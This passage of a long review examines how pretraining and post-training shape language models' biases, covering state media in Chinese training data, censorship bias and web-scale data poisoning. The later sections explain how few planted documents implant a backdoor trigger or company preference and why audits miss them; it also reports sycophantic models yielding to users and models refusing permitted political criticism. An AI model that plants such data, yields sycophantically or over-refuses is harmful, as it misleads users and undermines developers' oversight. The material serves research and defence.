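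| Models grouped by | OLMo and T5, 32 biases | OLMo and T5, 6,000 scenarios | Llama 2 and Mistral, 6,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Clustering program | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. Using the longer vectors, the clustering program separated the OLMo models from the T5 models with two exceptions, although it had no information about their base or fine-tuning data. The groups still overlapped heavily. In the 32-number version, models with the same base were on average 11 per cent closer together than models with different bases, and models with the same fine-tuning data were 4 per cent closer than those with different data. Fine-tuning data had a small but statistically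 significant effect on the longer vectors.

The belief bias scores show the same pattern. OLMo still averaged −0.23 after training on Flan, and T5 averaged 0.08 after training on Tulu 2.

The check on Llama 2 and Mistral gave similar numbers but is weaker evidence. It used six models, three on each base. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the base would occur by chance one time in ten. One source also released all three Mistral models, while other teams fine-tuned the Llama 2 models, so grouping the models by base also grouped them by who fine-tuned them. The check's one advantage over the main experiment is that its models had undergone full fine-tuning.

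### A base model is more than its corpus

In the main experiment, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They confirmed that this recovered at least 85 per cent of the usual gain on MMLU. It recovered much less of the biases, and this weaker fine-tuning makes the base model look more important. Google's full fine-tuning had moved T5's belief bias from −0.03 to 0.50, but the reduced version reached only 0.10. On in-group bias, which means favouring one's own group, Google's version scored 0.90 and the three new ones averaged 0.19.

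The base models also differ in much more than their training text. OLMo learned from Dolma and T5 from C4, but T5 also has 11 billion weights to OLMo's 7 billion, and a different architecture. Its training task was different too, since it learned to fill gaps in passages instead of always predicting the next token. Any of these differences could affect its responses, just as a design choice changed the stereotype scores of the n-gram models trained on Wikipedia. Cross-tuning therefore points to something before fine-tuning as the cause, but cannot show that it was the corpus.

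The effect of pretraining also includes chance, because each base model had been pretrained only once. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured stereotypes rather than cognitive biases in ten copies of a 410-million-weight Pythia model that differed only in their pretraining seed. On CrowS-Pairs, the overall score varied by 3.94 percentage points across the copies, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points.

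It is hard to say how general the result is, because the main experiment used only two base models, the check used only two more, and all four are old. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models released in 2025 or later on six biases. Anchoring still ran in the same direction as in humans, but four of the other five biases ran in the opposite direction in every model. The test used only five items per bias and did not examine which stage of training was responsible.

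### Changing only the text

Yahia and colleagues also examined 25 models of a billion weights each, whose developers had varied the pretraining text and kept the other settings fixed, so the comparison can isolate the effect of the corpus. The models had broadly similar stereotype profiles, and the differences between them were irregular. On StereoSet, a test similar to CrowS-Pairs, a model trained only on a version of Dolma preferred the stereotype 60.97 per cent of the time, and one trained only on a different web corpus, DCLM-Baseline, did so 61.92 per cent of the time. A model trained on a mixture with 75 per cent DCLM-Baseline scored 63.49 per cent, higher than either.

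If the proportions of text determined the score, the mixture should have scored between the two. Changing only the random seed gave a standard deviation of 0.84 points on this test in the smaller Pythia models, so much of the difference may be noise. The corpora also came largely from the English-language web and may contain many of the same stereotypes. The small differences therefore do not show that the training text is unimportant. Yahia and colleagues found that models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words were more closely associated in the training text. This link appeared early in pretraining and persisted afterwards.

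### The case for post-training

Evidence on opinions suggests that fine-tuning plays a much larger role. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a model. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' on 92 per cent of a sample of 100.

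The models quickly shifted toward the stances most common in their fine-tuning data. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38 in the smallest Llama model. Most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca's examples mostly expressed support, and training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and of a neutral answer by only 0.01.

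Bhatia and colleagues set pretraining aside, but they in effect ran a cross-tuning experiment with two families of base models, Llama and Qwen, and two fine-tuning data sets, WildChat and Alpaca. On immigration, the answers followed the fine-tuning data, as both families became largely neutral after WildChat and more supportive after Alpaca.

The team then applied preference optimisation and reported that it changed the models' values little. But with one popular data set, support on climate change rose by 0.20 and 0.27 under two of the three methods, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration. The team offers a good explanation for the smaller changes: the preferred and rejected replies in such data usually take the same stance. When they built pairs with opposite stances and marked the supportive reply as better, the DPO method raised support for immigration by 0.53, while PPO,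 which penalises a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, left it unchanged.

Later results support the idea that the content of the preference data matters. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a preference for harmless options appeared in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct at the preference stage, where the data compared chat replies. It did not appear in the Think version of Olmo 3, whose preference data compared the quality of reasoning. In a 2026 post on Gemini, Google DeepMind reported that versions with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the released models on safety tests. This suggests that the later stages contributed little, but it doesn't show how much pretraining and supervised fine-tuning each contributed.

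Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the balance of opinion in the fine-tuning data exactly. They took survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans gave different majority answers and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 11 mixtures, from all Republican answers to all Democratic ones. On reworded versions of the training questions, between 0 and 99 per cent of the model's answers that matched either party matched Democrats, depending on the mixture. The effect on other questions was smaller. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed the preference, while DPO on balanced data left it almost intact.

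### Where the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measure different things. A cognitive bias score is the difference between two answers from the same model, so if fine-tuning made both answers more cautious, much of the change would cancel out. Bhatia and colleagues measured the answers themselves, so the same change would appear in full. Their fine-tuning data also included opinions on the topics they tested, whereas Flan and Tulu 2 were not designed to teach anything about anchoring.

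Researchers still disagree about remedies. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers must address bias during pretraining rather than rely on post-training. Their evidence mostly concerns the probabilities of sentences, which can stay much the same while an assistant's answers change. The Olmo 3 models described earlier wrote about women considerably more often after post-training, and Liu and colleagues could shift a model's answers almost all the way from one party's to the other's.

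However, post-training starts with a model that already has biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained reward models based on Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. The pretrained models already showed the same difference. It narrowed during training but remained after 77,000 comparisons, and the researchers estimate that removing it would take about 100,000 or more. Like Itzhak and colleagues, they used LoRA and compared base models that differ in more than their pretraining text.

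The content of later training also affects how much of a value learned early survives. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), training for helpfulness weakened a concern for animals that models had acquired in midtraining, while training on code preserved it.

One aspect of a behaviour can appear early in training and another late. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 saved versions. They gave each model a short moral story with a verdict written in as the model's own answer, had the user disagree, and measured how often the model changed the verdict. Most models already gave way to the user before post-training, and post-training usually changed the overall rate only modestly. In Olmo 3 7B the tendency rose sharply in midtraining, as soon as the data included instructions, so a model may have learned from more than ordinary web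 text even before post-training.

But post-training mostly determined which stories a model gave way on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these stories for six released models, after accounting for how often each model changed its verdict without any pressure. Predictions based on the version saved after preference optimisation removed 85 to 98 per cent of the remaining error. Those based on the base model removed at most 15 per cent, and those based on a different assistant built on the same base removed at most 44 per cent. An auditor could therefore use a base model to estimate roughly how prone its descendants are to giving way, but would have to test each released assistant to find out where it does.

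## Chinese state media in multilingual training data

Researchers struggle to connect opinions in a training corpus with a model's answers, partly because most of those opinions have no single author. Scripted news is easier to trace because many outlets print it in nearly the same words. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for such text from China in an open corpus, tested whether commercial models could reproduce it, and trained a model on it. They then compared chatbots' answers in different languages, first about China and then about 37 other countries.

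### Searching for copied text

The team searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus that draws on Common Crawl and holds 189.5 million Chinese documents. They compared those documents with two collections of official text, which they call state-coordinated media: news articles that China's Publicity Department had scripted, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Chinese Communist Party's study app.

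The study's companion website explains the matching in *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program first split each document into words. It then listed every run of five consecutive words and calculated the cosine similarity between the document's list and those of the official texts. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the formula reduces to

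similarity = shared runs ÷ √(runs in one document × runs in the other).

A document matched if its similarity to either collection was at least 0.2. For example, two 504-word articles each contain 500 five-word runs. If they share a 104-word passage, they have 100 runs in common, so their similarity is 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2, just enough for a match. The method can therefore detect a page that copied only part of an official article. It would also match a critic's page that quoted the article at length, and it would miss a copy that changed every fifth word, because every five-word run would be different.

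About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, and highest, at 24 per cent, among those that used terms connected with the Party's plenums, the full meetings of its Central Committee.

The overall figure of 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but this comparison exaggerates the gap. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* counted official wording wherever it appeared, but counted Wikipedia only on its own site. Only about 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news domains. Those make up 0.12 × 1.64% = 0.2% of the Chinese text, about five times Wikipedia's share. Many developers also add a separate copy of Wikipedia to their training data.

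The other 88 per cent of the matches, about 2.7 million documents, show how copying can turn a direct bias into an indirect one. An article that praises a policy is skewed about that policy wherever it appears. If it is on a government website, an auditor can see who published it and a developer can exclude the whole site. Once apps and ordinary web pages have reposted the article, the address no longer identifies the source. A developer who blocked every known government and news domain would remove only about 370,000 of the matching documents. Deduplication could miss copies that someone had shortened or combined with other text.

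A search by domain would also find mostly different documents from those found by matching text. Government addresses under gov.cn and chinacourt.org supply about 2.3 million documents, or 1.65 per cent of the Chinese documents with reliable addresses. The text matches make up almost the same percentage, but no more than 370,000 documents can be in both sets. Most government pages contain something other than scripted news.

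In languages with little text on the web, state media can make up a much larger share of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media's share of web data is as high as 17.8 per cent for Uyghur. The study identifies state media by outlet, so this figure would not include copies on unrelated sites.

### Completing official phrases

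OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot run the same search on it. Waight's team instead tested five of the companies' models for memorisation: GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose 1,000 20-word phrases especially typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of general Chinese web text. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and recorded its most likely continuation.

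*Memorization Evidence*, also on the companion website, gives the scoring rule. The edit distance between two texts is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The team divided this by the length of the text and counted a phrase as memorised if the result was below 0.4. If the real ending had 20 characters, a model could get seven of them wrong and the phrase would still count as memorised.

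The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general phrases. These rates do not measure the share of official text in the training data, because a model can memorise a sentence that is repeated often in the data and retain little of the text that appears only once.

A correct completion is good evidence that the model learned from state-coordinated text or copies of it, but weaker evidence that it saw that exact sentence. Official Chinese prose relies on set formulas, and a model that has read enough of it could guess the end of a new sentence. The general web phrases do not control for this because they are less formulaic. Testing a model on phrases from official articles published after its training ended would show how often it guesses correctly. Even a perfect match would not show which website the text came from.

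### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such text can change a model's answers, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that they chose it because its training data contained little or no Chinese state media. They trained separate versions on scripted news, on other articles from state-controlled media and on general Chinese text from CulturaX. A judge then compared each version's answers with those of a Llama 2 model trained to follow instructions but given no extra pretraining. If the extra text made no difference, each version would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

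*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* compares the effects of training a model on scripted news, other state media and general text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to almost 80 per cent of Chinese-language prompts about China's leaders, institutions and politics. All three kinds of text moved the model in this direction, but scripted news had the largest effect and general text the smallest, so the content of the articles mattered as well as their language and style. Without the comparison texts, the team could not have ruled out that the model had simply become better at Chinese or picked up attitudes common on the Chinese web.

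The comparison with general text may understate the state's influence. Some of that text is copied from official sources, if it resembles CulturaX as a whole, and much of the rest comes from people writing under censorship.

The 80 per cent rate measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so it could be that high even if every change in tone was slight. But some changes were large. When the team asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model said that China was a democracy, not an autocracy.

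Like the partisan models that Feng's team trained, this model received concentrated text late in its training, which probably exaggerates the effect. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that recently added documents have more influence. In CulturaX, by contrast, only about one in 61 Chinese documents matched official text.

The training also affected answers in other languages, most of all in Traditional Chinese and Japanese. The researchers attribute this to the characters, and therefore tokens, that these languages share with the Simplified Chinese of the training articles. The word for "politics", for example, is 政治 in all three. When training changes how a model responds to those tokens, the change can carry over to any language that uses them. Japanese is the stronger evidence for this explanation because it is unrelated to Chinese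 apart from its borrowed words and characters.

The effect was weaker in English, so if commercial models learned from similar text, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

The team tested this prediction by putting the same political questions to commercial models in both languages. Nine raters compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from, and they chose the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the result was no different from chance, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

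Language models acting as judges rated the answer to the Chinese-language prompt as more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o judged the OpenAI models and Opus judged the Anthropic ones, so both judged their own answers as well. For GPT-3.5, human judges produced a result close to the automatic one.

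Researchers who write their own questions may choose wording that brings out a difference. Waight and colleagues therefore also used questions that real people had asked, taken from Chinese question-and-answer sites and from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Bhatia's team used for fine-tuning. The models' answers showed the same tendency. The tendency was stronger in larger models and extended to questions about Russia and North Korea.

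Other studies have found similar gaps on narrower subjects. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. It cites a 2024 study by Zhou and Zhang in which GPT models gave more pro-China answers in Chinese on subjects such as the trade war with the United States.

A gap between a model's English and Chinese answers about the Chinese government does not show which answer is skewed. The Chinese answer may be too favourable, or the English answer may be too critical because English-language coverage of China is harsher than the facts justify. The gap also does not measure how favourable the model is overall, since a model that praises the government in both languages would have almost no gap.

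DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, comes close to this. Its Chinese answers about China beat its English ones only 59 per cent of the time, because the English ones already described the political system in official terms. To compare models directly, the *Cross-Model Audit* on the companion website uses the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each competitor a strength s such that

probability that A beats B = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)].

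Nine models each answered in Chinese and in English, and the more favourable answer won each comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 40 times the odds of the average model, so its answer would win about 40 of every 41 comparisons with an average model's. An auditor who looked only at the gap between languages would have ranked DeepSeek among the less worrying models.

### Repeating the tests on newer models

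The Nature article spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared in May 2026, the companies had retired most of the models it covered. The *Model Audit*, by the same team, therefore repeated the audits on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. It used 828 questions about six countries and averaged the verdicts of six judges from several companies, instead of relying on a single judge from the same developer. All nine models tested were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese.

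The repeat audit handled refusals differently. In the original, a refusal went to the judges like any other answer and usually lost to a real one. In the repeat, the team dropped every question that the model had refused in either language, which removed 23.8 per cent of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The questions a model refuses are likely to be the most sensitive, so the new results may leave out the cases where the gap matters most.

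Newer models also completed more of the official phrases, but better memorization may not be the only reason. The team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed them 256 tokens instead of 64. It counted a match anywhere in the output. It rescored the older outputs the same way, but they were shorter and so had fewer places for a match.

The training experiment used Llama 2, which was released in 2023. Current models learn from far more text and go through much longer post-training, so it is unclear whether a few thousand articles would affect them as much.

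### Thirty-seven countries

Many governments control their media, so Waight's team looked for the same pattern outside China. They needed languages whose text comes mostly from one country, since no single government can shape most of what is written in a language like Spanish. They found 37 countries that each had at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language. They asked four models about each country's politics, in that language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

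In countries with less press freedom, the models were more favourable to those in power when answering in the local language than in English. In the freest countries there was little difference, and sometimes the local-language answers were slightly less favourable. The *Cross-National Audit* on the companion website shows the same relationship for newer models.

This helps rule out some simpler explanations. If models were more flattering in every language other than English, or if English-language writers were equally harsh about all foreign governments, free countries would show the gap too. But English-language writers may be especially critical of governments that restrict the press, often with good reason, and that would produce the same pattern without any influence from state media.

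Press freedom is also correlated with other differences between countries. For example, a model may have little training text in the language of a poor and closed country and so give vaguer answers, which a judge could mistake for favourable ones. The authors describe this part of their evidence as correlational, and the case for a link between state media and the answers depends much more on the study of China.

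### Post-training and national points of view

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) presents the most direct challenge. Based on tests of 14 models, it argues that geopolitical bias originates in post-training and that the language of the prompt only strengthens or weakens it. Chinese prompts affected models differently. Baichuan, a Chinese model, became slightly less favourable to China when prompted in Chinese. Qwen, another Chinese model, was already so favourable to China in English that it could hardly become more so. The model from the French company Mistral was the only one to favour France after post-training, and it did so only when prompted in French.

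These results are compatible with the Llama 2 experiment. That experiment shows that training on state media can shift a model's answers, but it does not show that state media caused the gap in GPT-4o or Claude. Comparing two languages within one model also does not fully control for post-training. If a company does most of its post-training in English, the English answers will have moved furthest from what the model learned from the web.

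Other evidence suggests a cause that models from different companies share. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in their political neutral point as the choice of model did. The models also showed similar patterns across languages and topics. On average, each model's pattern correlated at 0.61 with the mean of the other ten. Training on overlapping web text would explain this well, and similar post-training methods might explain some of it too.

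*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared models' answers to 145 political questions. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between models from China and models from elsewhere was larger. This would be expected if refusals depend mainly on company policy and government regulation.

American companies' models can also apply foreign speech restrictions even when the language of the request stays the same. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, sent the same political requests about ten countries to ten models from an address in Australia. Osmonbekov reports that the models refused 34 per cent of requests for criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those involving freer ones. In nearly all of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia,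 Gemini 3 Pro cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarchy in its reasoning. Favourable news coverage in the training data is a poor explanation for such refusals. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid the problem.

Language can also bring out a national point of view where the government does not control the press. In *Same question, different history* (2026), models were more likely to credit inventions to a country's own inventors when asked in its language. For example, a student who asks in Portuguese about the first aeroplane may hear about the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont. Such national pride does not easily explain the results from the 37 countries, because people in free countries often celebrate their inventors while criticising their governments.

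Public opinion is harder to separate from state media. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models' answers about the war in Ukraine varied by language, and that the variation resembled national differences in public opinion, votes at the United Nations and aid to Ukraine. People's opinions may reflect what state media tell them, so a model could learn an official account from forum posts that share no wording with any official article.

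These effects can arise without anyone intending them. Waight and colleagues found no evidence that companies meant to please these governments or that governments wrote their news with chatbots in mind. However, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes their concern that states may now deliberately write news for this purpose.

### What censorship removes

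Text matching can find what a government has published but not what it has deleted. Suppose people write 1,000 web pages about a protest, 600 critical of the government and 400 favourable. If censors delete 500 of the critical pages, the critical share falls from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. To reach the same share by publishing, the government would have to add 2,000 favourable pages. A model that copied the proportions in its training text would criticise the government equally often in both cases, but only publishing would leave official wording for an auditor to find.

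Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use the term "censorship bias" to mean that a model trained on censored text may be less likely to express the views that censors remove. They compared answers in Simplified and Traditional Chinese. People in mainland China mostly use Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong, where there is less online censorship, mostly use Traditional ones. The same sentence can be written in either script without changing a word, so this comparison avoids the differences in meaning that arise between Chinese and English.

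The researchers asked seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including blocked search terms and the names of political prisoners. As a control, they also asked about 491 ordinary nouns. They repeated each prompt ten times. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese described their farming, music and festivals and ended by mentioning "tense relations" with Han people. Its answer in Traditional Chinese described surveillance, concentration camps and genocide.

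They applied four tests to the answers. They counted refusals, measured how opinionated the wording was, and ran a classifier that distinguishes censored from uncensored Chinese writing. They also trained word vectors on the answers to see how closely the subjects were associated with positive and negative adjectives. The table shows how many of the seven models showed a statistically significant difference between the scripts on each test.

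| Test | Prompt in Chinese: sensitive subjects | Prompt in Chinese: ordinary nouns | Prompt in English: sensitive subjects | Prompt in English: ordinary nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Opinionated wording | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Censorship classifier | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Word vectors | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

For the last two columns, the researchers asked in English for an answer in one script or the other. Across all the tests, 32 of 56 results were significant for sensitive subjects and 18 of 56 for ordinary nouns, which served as controls. The difference supports the censorship explanation, but the significant control results mean that something else also makes answers differ between the scripts. There were also more than twice as many answers about sensitive subjects, which made small differences easier to detect.

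Regional vocabulary may be part of the reason. The classifier was trained to distinguish Baidu Baike, a censored mainland encyclopedia, from Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers converted Traditional answers to Simplified characters before scoring them, but this did not change the choice of words. "Software", for instance, is usually *ruanjian* on the mainland and *ruanti* in Taiwan. The classifier correctly labelled 91 per cent of a separate set of news articles, but those came from Chinese state media and the New York Times, which differ in more than censorship.

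The refusal results are the hardest to interpret because the researchers counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, and with prompts in Chinese, five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional than in Simplified. The classifier test also contradicted the prediction for the two Claude models, labelling almost none of their Simplified answers as censored but a substantial share of their Traditional ones. The conclusion that every model shows censorship bias therefore depends on a generous standard, though the evidence for GPT-4o is fairly consistent.

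Ahmed and colleagues could not examine the models' training data. They found that Common Crawl contained pages from 325 of 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls, so such text was available, but they could not tell how much of it any model learned from. Their method also cannot distinguish missing criticism from added propaganda, since either could produce a Simplified Chinese answer about the Uyghurs that leaves out the camps.

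## Small amounts of text planted on the web

About one in 61 of the Chinese documents in CulturaX contained official wording, so an auditor who read a few hundred of them would probably find some. Someone who wants to influence a model could plant far less text than that. Researchers call it data poisoning when someone puts text where developers are likely to collect it in order to change how a model behaves. An audit that reports only what share of a corpus each kind of text makes up could easily miss planted text. Whether this matters depends on how much of that text ends up in the corpus and how much is needed to change the model's behavior.

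### From a comment to a corpus

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that outsiders add to other people's websites could end up in a training corpus. They concentrated on public comments. Of 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release, 3.4 per cent carried comments. The team replaced those comments with test messages in saved copies of the pages, so they posted nothing on live websites. The extractor kept 71.9 per cent of the messages, and 5.5 per cent of the pages then passed the filters used for Dolma 3. The chance that a message planted on a random page would reach the corpus is therefore

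0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

Wikipedia makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, so Graf and colleagues conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia supplies. But their 0.13 per cent figure for comments is a share of crawled pages, most of which developers discard, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the documents they keep. If pages with comments pass the filters as often as other pages do, they make up 0.034 × 0.719, or about 2.4 per cent, of the filtered documents.

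In other ways the comparison exaggerates the threat. Someone would have to comment on every page that allows comments to reach 0.13 per cent, and the team found no planted text in Dolma 3. A test message averaged 37.5 words, a small part of most pages, whereas all the text in a Wikipedia article comes from Wikipedia. Some websites also block automated comments in ways that can't be seen from a saved page.

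Online advertisements also put outsiders' text on many websites, but hardly any of it reaches a training corpus because Common Crawl saves each page before the advertisements load.

### Planted preferences between companies

Graf and colleagues then trained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3, adding short passages that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The passages made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent of the tokens. The team measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the planted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. For models without planted text, the rate was 51 to 57 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to this rate, in the base models and after supervised fine-tuning on clean examples.

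| Weights | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

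At the highest rate, every base model moved by about 20 points. Fine-tuning weakened the effect, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept 40 per cent of the effect, the 709-million-weight model kept 4 per cent, and the largest kept 14 per cent. At the two lower rates, the two largest models kept between 14 and 21 per cent.

After fine-tuning, the largest model kept only a small preference, however much text the team had planted. It was 2.6 points at the highest rate and 2.3 at the lowest, though the rates differed by a factor of 100. The team used only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, so effects of this size may be noise. An auditor who tested only the fine-tuned version would find almost nothing, even though the base model had a clear preference. That could matter to anyone who builds a different assistant on the same base. But even the largest of these models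 is tiny by current standards, and commercial post-training is far more extensive.

### Why a secret phrase needs so few documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested a different kind of behaviour, a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the phrase made the model write gibberish.

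The researchers pretrained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into their training text. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

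An auditor who sampled the corpus would probably miss the planted documents. If documents in the largest corpus averaged 1,000 tokens, it would contain 260 million documents. An auditor who drew 500,000 of them at random, as Ceron's team did from Dolma 3, would find 0.48 planted documents on average and would have a 62 per cent chance of finding none.

To see why the size of the corpus mattered so little, suppose that it contains N ordinary documents, that a fraction m of them concern the same subject as the planted text, and that there are k planted documents. Among all the documents on that subject, the planted share is

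k ÷ (k + mN).

Ordinary documents do not contain the trigger phrase, so every document that does is planted, however large the corpus is. The model learns what should follow the phrase from these documents alone, and it needs only enough of them to learn the pattern.

Planted documents about a familiar subject are diluted by ordinary documents about it. If one ordinary document in a million discusses the subject, 250 planted documents make up 96 per cent of the relevant text in a corpus of 10 million documents, 20 per cent in a corpus of a billion and 2.4 per cent in a corpus of 10 billion. If a model repeated claims in proportion to how often they appeared in its training data, the same 250 documents would have much less effect as the corpus grew. On this reasoning, planting a backdoor depends on the number of planted documents, while changing what a model generally says about a subject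 depends on their share of the relevant text.

### Do beliefs really depend on share?

The experiments on beliefs only partly support this reasoning. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 well-known facts and varied the share of texts that stated a false alternative. With 10 per cent false texts, the models preferred the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to between 27 and 33 per cent when half the texts were false, and to more than 55 per cent when at least nine in ten were. Because the length of training was fixed, a higher share also meant more false texts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of their share from the effect of their number.

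Graf's results offer some evidence that the effect of planted text depends more on its amount than on its share of the training data. The models were trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the 65-million-weight model was trained on roughly 260,000 planted tokens at the 0.01 per cent rate, and the 709-million-weight model on roughly 284,000 at the 0.001 per cent rate. The base models moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the planted text was ten times as diluted for the larger one. With ten times as much planted text in each, they moved by 18.6 and 17.6 points. When the share was held at 0.001 per cent, the effect rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest.

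A possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Graf's team increased model size and the amount of text together, so their results cannot confirm this. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text for models of the same size, but only with a backdoor. The missing experiment for beliefs would keep the model and the planted documents the same and change only the number of ordinary documents on the same subject.

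Other kinds of damage do seem to depend on the share of the training data that is corrupted. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse a model predicts clean text after some of its training tokens have been corrupted, and finds that this decline follows an approximate power law in the corrupted fraction.

False claims also influence a model more when they are consistent. In the main experiments of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, small models saw each mathematical problem once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability. When the errors all followed one false rule, that share fell to 49 per cent, so the model did not favour the correct solution. Propaganda that repeats one version of a story resembles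 the single false rule more than the random errors.

### The Pravda network

The most disputed real case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that republish Russian state media and Telegram channels in bulk. By late October 2026 it had published more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages, according to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026). A French government agency exposed the network in 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea. The European Union imposed sanctions on TigerWeb in July 2025, but the network still adds around 18,000 articles a day.

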